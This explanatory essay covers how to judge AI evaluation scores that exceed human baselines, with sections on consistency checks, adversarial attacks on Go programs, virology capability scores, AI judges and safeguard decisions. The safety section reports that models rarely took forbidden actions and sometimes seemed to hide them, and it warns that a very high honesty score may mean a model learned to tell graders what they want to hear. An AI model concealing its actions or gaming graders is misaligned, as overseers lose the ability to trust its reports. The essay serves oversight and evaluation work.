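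When the correct answers aren't known, evaluators can ask experts who were persuaded by the model which fact changed their minds, such as an overlooked blood result, and then check that fact. They can also show a second group of experts the model's best argument for the opposite answer. If that argument is just as persuasive, the first group's change of mind is poor evidence that the model was right.

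### Consistency checks when nobody knows the answer

Some questions have no known answer and no expert who could judge one. For these, Fluri and colleagues look for contradictions in the model's answers. They choose questions whose true answers must follow a known rule, and check whether the model's answers follow it too. For example, the probabilities that an event will and won't happen must add up to 100 percent. If the model's answers break the rule, at least one is wrong, although the check doesn't show which.

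A contradiction also sets a minimum size for the error. If the true probability of an event is t, and the model gives p for the event and q for its opposite, then

|p − t| + |q − (1 − t)| ≥ |p + q − 1|

If a model forecasts a 70 percent chance that an event will happen and a 50 percent chance that it won't, the forecasts add up to 120 percent, so their errors total at least 20 points and at least one is off by 10 or more. Similarly, if a model contradicts itself on 10 percent of pairs of yes-or-no questions, at least 5 percent of its answers are wrong, because each contradictory pair contains at least one wrong answer. Evaluators can therefore calculate, without any labels, that its accuracy on those questions is at most 95 percent.

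Fluri and colleagues applied the idea to Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays better than any person. It rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Changes that make no difference to the game should leave the rating almost the same.

| Change to the position | Positions tested | Rating moved by more than 0.1 | Rating moved by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect a board with no pawns | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
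| Play the move the program recommends | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two sides | 400,000 | 0.07% | Under 0.01% |

In one position from a master-level game, the program recommended a blunder that cut its own estimate of Black's winning chances from 68 percent to 0. Large errors were rare in random positions, but a search designed to find them found up to nine times more. Letting the program search eight times as much reduced the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6.

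Leela Chess Zero contradicts itself but still beats people, who also make mistakes. Contradictions therefore disprove the claim that a model is always right, but not the claim that it is better than experts on average. They are most useful for finding individual decisions to review. In a test of 1,560 bail cases, GPT-3.5-turbo denied bail in 78 of them but granted it after researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse. The researchers could tell that something was wrong without knowing the right decision.

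Passing the checks is much weaker evidence. A forecaster that answers "50 percent" to everything never contradicts itself about opposite events, reworded questions or conditional probabilities. A chess program that rated every position as a draw would pass all four checks in the table. A model's answers about a subject can also be consistent but wrong, which is why unsupervised elicitation can settle on the wrong set of labels.

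Developers can also improve the result of one check without making the model more coherent. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, serious contradictions between opposites fell from 10.9 to 2.9 percent of pairs. Serious violations of Bayes' rule, which links the conditional probabilities of two events, rose from 58.8 to 68.6 percent of question sets. That is only five more of the 51 sets and could be chance, but there was no sign that the prompt reduced these violations too. Evaluators should therefore include some checks that developers have not used in training or prompting.

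### Weak spots behind a high average

KataGo is far stronger than the best human players, yet Wang and colleagues trained an adversary that beat it in more than 97 percent of games. They trained the adversary on games against a fixed copy of KataGo, using less than 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by luring it into surrounding a small group of stones and then surrounding KataGo's ring from outside. As *Adversarial policies in Go* explains, KataGo has many chances to save the ring, but it still predicts that it will win long after the position is lost. Human experts have learned the method and used it to beat several leading programs.

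KataGo chooses a move by exploring possible continuations, and researchers measure this effort in *visits*. More visits make it stronger, but the adversary still won 72 percent of games when KataGo used 10 million per move. KataGo's average results against ordinary opponents don't reveal this weakness. Even if one opponent in a thousand used the attack, KataGo's overall win rate would fall by only about 0.1 percentage points.

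*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three kinds of defence by training new adversaries against each.

| Defence | Visits per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on examples of the attack (December 2023 version) | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same approach with more examples (May 2024 version) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
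| A different type of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped. After the nine rounds, the program lost only a few percent of games to the attacks it had trained against, and one new adversary's win rate fell from 81 percent at 512 visits to 4 percent at 4,096. More search also helped the December 2023 version, whose losses fell to 27 percent at 65,536 visits, according to *Beyond the Board*. But Tseng and colleagues always found a new attack that worked, including one in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. A test that only replays known attacks will therefore make a program look safer than it is, so the attacker has to be free to adapt to the latest defence.

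Weak spots can also show up without an attacker. Kelly and colleagues' exam has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into families of four similar ones. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. When models got credit for a family only if they answered consistently across all four questions and repeated tries, the average for those five fell to 85.8 percent.

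Some fall is inevitable, because a stricter rule gives a model more chances to fail. With four tries at each of four questions, a model that made random errors 3 percent of the time would get all 16 answers right in only 61 percent of families (0.97¹⁶). The models did much better than that, which suggests that their errors cluster in particular families. Kelly and colleagues also found that visual perception accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers, which fits this explanation. A user who knows where the errors cluster can avoid relying on the model there, but the single-try average doesn't show where they are.

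The exam overstates how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong. People make slips too, especially over many repeated questions. To show that experts are more reliable than a model, evaluators would have to give the experts the same repeated tries.

### How strongly to word the claim

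The wording of a claim should match the evidence behind it. Each claim in the table needs the evidence in its own row and in all the rows above.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| "Beats this baseline on this test" | A lead over a named group, under stated conditions, that is larger than chance would explain |
| "Does this test's tasks better than these experts" | Sound labels and metric, a fair comparison, and no sign of leaked answers or shortcuts |
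| "More accurate than these experts on cases like these" | An independent criterion and new cases |
| "More accurate than experts at this task" | A representative range of real cases, and the best available experts with their usual tools and colleagues |
| "More reliable than experts at this task" | Consistent results over repeated tries, no important group of cases where experts do better, and a determined search for failures |

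A model earns the last description only if its failures are rarer or less serious than those of experts. KataGo doesn't qualify because it loses to a trick that an amateur can defeat, but it could accurately be called "stronger than top professionals in ordinary play." GPT-5.4's result on HealthBench Professional supports only the first wording, since physicians' criteria and an AI grader determined the scores.

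Some achievements are better described without comparing them to experts. Poplin and colleagues' network accurately predicts sex from retinal photographs, and calling it "better than doctors" would add little because doctors don't perform this task.

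## What overseers should do with a score above the ceiling

People who decide whether to release, restrict or keep training a model often have to act before anyone has finished checking its scores. How much proof they should ask for depends on which mistake would do more harm.

Suppose a model outscores experts on a test of dangerous knowledge, and p is the probability that it really has the ability. Ignoring a real danger costs M, and adding safeguards against a danger that doesn't exist costs F. Safeguards are the better choice when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which means

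p > F / (F + M)

If missing a danger is 20 times as bad as adding needless safeguards, then safeguards are justified when the probability that the score is real exceeds 1/21, or about 5 percent. Overseers should therefore treat the score as real until the evidence puts the probability below that threshold.

A high score for safety or honesty could lead overseers to relax oversight of a model that isn't safe, which is a worse mistake than keeping oversight that isn't needed. If it is 20 times as bad, overseers should treat the score as suspect and keep their oversight in place until they are at least 20/21, or about 95 percent, sure that the score is real.

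How strong the evidence must be depends on the decision. A high virology score may justify restricting access to a model, but a laboratory should ask for much stronger evidence before relying on the model's advice.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the Center for AI Safety built the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) to measure how well people and models solve practical problems in virus laboratories. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 experts contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work, and 322 remained after review, editing and trials with non-experts.

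| Who answered | Score |
|---|---|
| Expert virologists with internet access, on their own specialties | 22.1% |
| OpenAI's o3 (2025) | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.5, pre-release version (April 2026) | 52.0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 57.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | 58% |

The first two figures come from *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, which also reports that o3 beat 94 percent of the experts on questions in their own fields. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 beat all of the experts. Small differences between models mean little, since Claude Opus 5 fell from 59 to 55 percent and Claude Mythos 5 rose from 56 to 59 when Anthropic updated its version of the test, reversing their order. But changes of that size could not remove a lead of more than 30 points over the experts.

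Virologists can know a lot about their field and still score as low as these experts did, because in SecureBio's multiple-response format an answer counts only if it includes every correct option. Someone who judges each of five options correctly 74 percent of the time gets the whole question right 22 percent of the time (0.74⁵). A score of 58 percent would require judging about 90 percent of the options correctly. On this account, the model does lead the experts, but by less than the ratio of the two scores suggests.

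In the system cards it publishes with new models, Anthropic calls a VCT score notable if it reaches the experts' average of 22.1 percent. The card for Mythos 5.1 doesn't treat such a score as proof that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make known biological weapons. It says this ability is hard to judge with full confidence, and that Anthropic "conservatively treated" earlier models as having it. The company therefore gives Mythos 5.1 the same protections, including filters that block dangerous requests and security against theft of the model.

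Anthropic has a higher threshold for models that could replace the few world-leading specialists needed to develop new weapons. It decided that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed that threshold, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgment and mistakes that take expertise to catch. It still restricted access to some research biology capabilities.

When a model scores above a human reference, overseers can also lose evidence. Anthropic once used a set of AI research tasks to rule out dangerous research ability, since a model that failed them probably lacked it. Mythos Preview exceeded the top human thresholds on all of them. Anthropic acknowledged that the tasks no longer show that a model lacks this ability, and that its own judgments increasingly rest on subjective assessments.

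A score below the line can mislead too. One of those tasks was to make code run faster, and the threshold equivalent to eight hours of human work was a 200-fold speed-up. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 190-fold with its standard tools and 427-fold with experimental ones. Refusals can also be mistaken for ignorance. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90 percent of another SecureBio test but did better than GPT-5.5 on the questions it answered.

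### The cost of false alarms

One objection to this policy is that it will produce many false alarms, and Anthropic's own trials give that objection some support. Twelve biologists with PhDs used Mythos Preview to write a full protocol for a difficult virology procedure. None of their protocols was complete, and they averaged 4.3 critical failures out of a possible 18, each of which would have ruined the procedure. The company would have considered an average below 1.8 notable. So a model that scored 2.6 times as high as experts on the VCT still didn't enable skilled biologists to complete this task in the 16 hours they had. It did help more than Opus 4.6, whose users averaged 6.6 failures.

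Applying safeguards after every alarm can be worthwhile even when most alarms are false. Suppose 100 models trigger the alarm and only 10 are dangerous. Needless safeguards on one model do 1 unit of harm, and a missed danger again does 20. Safeguards on all 100 then do 90 units of harm, while ignoring every alarm does 200. The policy does more harm than good when fewer than 1 in 21 alarms are real, or fewer than 1 in 11 if safeguards prevent only half the harm. Overseers can reduce the harm from safeguards by choosing reversible measures and by exempting vetted researchers from filters, as Anthropic does. They should also measure how often safeguards block legitimate work. SecureBio has a set of 542 prompts for this purpose, divided into those a model should refuse and those it should answer.

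A more serious problem is that every leading model now sets off the alarm, so overseers can no longer use the experts' average on the VCT to tell which models need more protection. Overseers need harder comparison points, such as trials of what people can do with a model's help, or the best human performance instead of the average. Anthropic already uses some of these. In its exercises with Mythos Preview, a panel of experts rated the model's help from 0 to 4. The alarm for the higher threshold required at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, to give it a 4, and none did.

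### Safety scores that look too good

Anthropic described Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model "by essentially all available measures." In the same document, it reported rare cases in which its models took clearly forbidden actions, and even rarer ones in which they seemed to hide them deliberately. Both statements can be true, because rare failures barely change an average. If a model passes all of 1,000 safety scenarios, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent (the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval). At a million uses a day, that would be 3,000 failures a day.

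An honesty score above the noise ceiling is a warning sign. Suppose 50 of 1,000 reference labels on a yes-or-no honesty test are wrong, and a model matches 980 of the labels. Only 950 labels are correct, so the model gave the wrong answer that the graders expected at least 30 times. It may have learned to say what graders want to hear, which is the fault an honesty test should detect.

To show that such a score is real, evaluators need situations where they know the truth independently, for example because they planted the facts. These situations should be new to the model and look like ordinary use. Consistency checks can add evidence where nobody knows the truth. Until they have the results, overseers should keep the monitoring and human approval they would want for a model with an average score.

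### Training after the model has passed its labels

Training a model on labels pushes its answers towards the labels wherever the two disagree. This helps while the labels are more accurate than the model, but can do harm once they aren't. The table assumes 1,000 yes-or-no training items, labels that are 90 percent accurate, and independent errors.

| Model's accuracy | Disagreements | Label is right | Model is right |
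|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 340 | 270 | 70 |
| 90% | 180 | 90 | 90 |
| 96% | 132 | 36 | 96 |

At 96 percent accuracy, almost three-quarters of the corrections are wrong. The turning point comes when the model is as accurate as its labels, whether or not their errors are independent. This is because the share of items that only the model gets right, minus the share that only the label gets right, always equals the difference between their accuracies.

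Wrong corrections do the most damage when they are systematic, because random errors largely cancel out. As with a learned reward, developers should keep checking the model against evidence they don't train on, in this case a small set of expert-checked items, and stop training if its accuracy falls.

Overseers can then relabel everything, adjudicate the disagreements or find another source of feedback. Adjudication usually takes the least work. In the last row of the table, experts would review 132 items instead of 1,000 and reduce the wrong labels from 100 to 4. Adjudication works less well when the model has learned the labels' mistakes, so experts should also check a sample of the agreements.

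### Why an AI judge's approval may mean little

Suppose a model is right 90 percent of the time, and an AI judge approves 90 percent of its correct answers. The value of that approval depends on how many wrong answers the judge also approves.

| Judge approves this share of wrong answers | Chance that an approved answer is right |
|---|---|
| 10% | 99% |
| 80%, because it shares the model's errors | 91% |

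In the second case, approval raises confidence by only one percentage point.

Goel and colleagues, whose weak-to-strong experiments appeared earlier, developed a measure of shared errors called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement):

CAPA = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models would pick the same option if each chose at random according to its own probabilities. Chance agreement is how often independent models with the same accuracies would agree. For example, two models that are each right on 90 percent of four-option questions would agree 81.3 percent of the time by chance (0.9² + 0.1²/3). If they actually agree 88 percent of the time, their CAPA is 0.36. A CAPA of 0 means they agree no more than independent models would, and 1 is the maximum.

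Nine models judged the answers of 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions without seeing the correct answers. The researchers measured accuracy and similarity separately, using multiple-choice versions of the same questions. The correlation between a judge's scores and the other models' similarity to it averaged 0.84. With accuracy controlled for, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 depending on the judge, and was statistically significant for all nine. Similarity therefore accounted for roughly 12 to 42 percent of the variation in scores that accuracy left unexplained.

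In one case, a large Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model right 71 percent of the time and a large Llama model right 67 percent of the time, but on the multiple-choice versions, the small Qwen model scored 41 percent and the Llama model 51 percent. Using a judge from another company doesn't solve the problem, because the bias extended to similar models from other families.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when different companies developed them. If that trend has continued, AI judges are becoming less independent as people rely on them more. The researchers caution that their findings are only correlations. Multiple-choice accuracy is also an imperfect measure of skill at written answers, so some of the apparent bias towards similar models could be credit for skill that the accuracy figures missed.

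Overseers can test a judge by giving it wrong answers from the model they want to grade and counting how many it approves. A less accurate judge is sometimes the better choice. If the model is right 90 percent of the time, a judge that approves 99 percent of its right answers and 60 percent of its wrong ones is 93 percent accurate, and 94 percent of the answers it approves are right. A judge that approves 90 percent of the right answers and 20 percent of the wrong ones is only 89 percent accurate, but 98 percent of the answers it approves are right.

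### Replacements for direct human grading

Critiques and debate let human graders check a few specific points without solving the whole problem. In a critique, a model points out possible flaws in an answer, and a person decides whether they are real. In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers.

Anthropic's 2026 tests offer indirect evidence about such help. Experts found that Mythos Preview often developed a user's flawed idea instead of challenging it. Mythos 5.1 readily revised over-optimistic plans when someone questioned them, but users who didn't know what to question tended to keep its errors. In another exercise, five teams used the model to plan a defence against a crop disease. The two teams with specialists scored slightly higher than the three without, though graders couldn't reliably tell the plans apart. The specialists noticed that several resistance genes conflicted,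 which the model had not flagged.

These results suggest that a model's help can bring a generalist close to a specialist's level, but that the remaining gap includes flaws the model misses, which a critique from the same model wouldn't reveal to a grader. Debate rewards one model for finding the other's mistakes, but it can't expose a mistake that neither model detects. The exercise had only five teams and did not test grading, so it can't show how accurate assisted graders would be.

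Checking **verifiable outcomes** doesn't require a grader's opinion. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that training on automatically checked answers has substantially improved models' reasoning in mathematics and programming. They warn that feedback becomes more vulnerable to shared errors and exploitation as it relies less on independent evidence. Many tasks, such as open-ended questions, have no outcome that a program can check.

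An automated test is useful only to the extent that its score reflects the outcome that matters. Anthropic ran a good one in biology, testing Mythos Preview on unpublished RNA sequences whose function the company's partner, Dyno Therapeutics, already knew. The model had to predict the sequences' function and design better ones. It beat more than 90 percent of 57 skilled people at prediction, but not the best of them, and the score didn't depend on anyone's opinion. Anthropic plans to retire another automated test, of DNA designs, because its rules may reject approaches that would work and pass designs that wouldn't.

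**Small sets of expert labels** can cover tasks that have no such outcome, but they are expensive and need regular replacement. In Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, the usefulness of a test item for comparing leading models is

usefulness = φ(item's difficulty − models' ability) × (1 − exposure)

The function φ is highest when an item's difficulty matches the model's ability, and exposure rises from 0 to 1 as developers or models become familiar with the item. Items therefore lose value as models improve, and only scarce experts can write harder ones. Esposito and Zhang conclude that the cost of replacing items will rise ever faster, but that conclusion follows from their assumption about what difficult items cost. Their evidence on pay comes from a company that supplies expert labour.

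A handful of experts can also disagree widely. Of the three chemistry experts who assessed Mythos 5.1, two found its help comparable to that of a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it 0 out of 4.

Evaluators can get a more precise estimate from the same expert labels by using them to correct an AI judge. Suppose the judge approves 94 percent of 10,000 answers. Experts grade a random 400 of these and approve 356 (89 percent), while the judge approves 376 of the same 400 (94 percent). The judge's approval rate is 5 points too high on the sample, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 is 89 percent. If the experts and the judge disagree on 28 of the 400, the margin of error is about 2.6 points, compared with 3.1 for the experts' labels alone. This gain in precision is modest. The main benefit is that the correction removes the judge's average bias, including bias from errors it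 shares with the model.

Overseers can use different replacements for different tasks. A sensible arrangement uses outcomes wherever they are trustworthy, expert labels for a random sample of the remaining tasks, and critiques to help the experts work faster. The experts should record their own answers before they read the critiques, to guard against critiques that are persuasive but wrong.

### A proposed limit on superhuman AI

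In November 2026, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on how far models may exceed human ability, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested *perplexity* as a shared measure (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*).

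Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of a text. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Companies usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the *loss*. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss on private code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and that models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

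Jared Kaplan, a cofounder of Anthropic, replied on December 4. He published his company's own loss curve but pointed out that each company measures loss on its own code, so the figures aren't comparable. The mathematics supports him:

loss = unpredictability of the text + model's shortfall

The first term is the lowest loss any model can be expected to reach, and it differs between collections of code. Suppose it is 0.50 for one company's code and 0.60 for another's, and both companies' models have a shortfall of 0.25. Their losses are 0.75 and 0.85. A limit of 0.76 would stop the first company but not the second, although their models predict equally well. To apply the same limit to both, overseers would have to test both models on the same secret text, ideally held by an outside evaluator.

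Kaplan also objected that perplexity measures a model before later training, which can make it much more capable. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. A limit on loss alone could lead companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for high-scoring outputs. Kaplan warned that this might be more dangerous.

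Perplexity also has no built-in human level. To say how far a model with a given loss exceeds human ability, companies would have to link that loss to tests that people also take, which have all the problems of human baselines. The link between 0.76 and open mathematical problems applies to OpenAI's models and might not hold for models trained differently.

Perplexity could still be useful as a one-way alarm. A loss below an agreed level would require stronger safeguards, but a loss above it would not clear a model for release. Because the alarm wouldn't have to capture every ability, the comparison of GPT-4o with o1 would not be a decisive objection. The threshold would still give companies a reason to shift effort into reinforcement learning, so an agreement would also need tests of finished models. Outside evaluators working inside companies, an idea raised in Kaplan's post, could run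 both kinds of test. According to The Rupture Brief, neither OpenAI essay includes outside checks.

### Decisions while the checks continue

| Finding | Likely explanation | Next check | What overseers may decide meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability score above the expert baseline | Real ability, or a format that lowers people's scores | Test what people can do with the model's help | Add safeguards now and review them when results arrive |
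| Dangerous-capability score below the baseline, with many refusals or basic tools | The test underestimates the model | Repeat it with refusals removed and better tools | Keep existing safeguards |
| Safety or honesty score above the noise ceiling | The model learned the graders' mistakes | Use new situations in which evaluators know the truth | Keep monitoring and human approval |
| Perfect safety score | Failures are rare, or the scenarios are too few or too easy | Search for failures and add scenarios | Allow only uses that could tolerate the highest plausible failure rate |
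| Experts side with the model in most disagreements with its training labels | The model has become more accurate than the labels | Adjudicate disagreements and a sample of agreements | Stop training on those labels |
| An AI judge approves almost everything | Good answers, or shared errors | Count how many known wrong answers it approves | Don't count its approval as independent evidence |
| Score above the share of valid test items | Leaked answers, or an overly strict count of faulty items | Block possible sources and change unstated details | Don't advertise the score, but keep any safeguards it triggered |
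| Score above professionals on an ordinary task | Real skill, or a weak human baseline | Compare with the usual team on new cases | Run a limited trial in which people still make the final decision |
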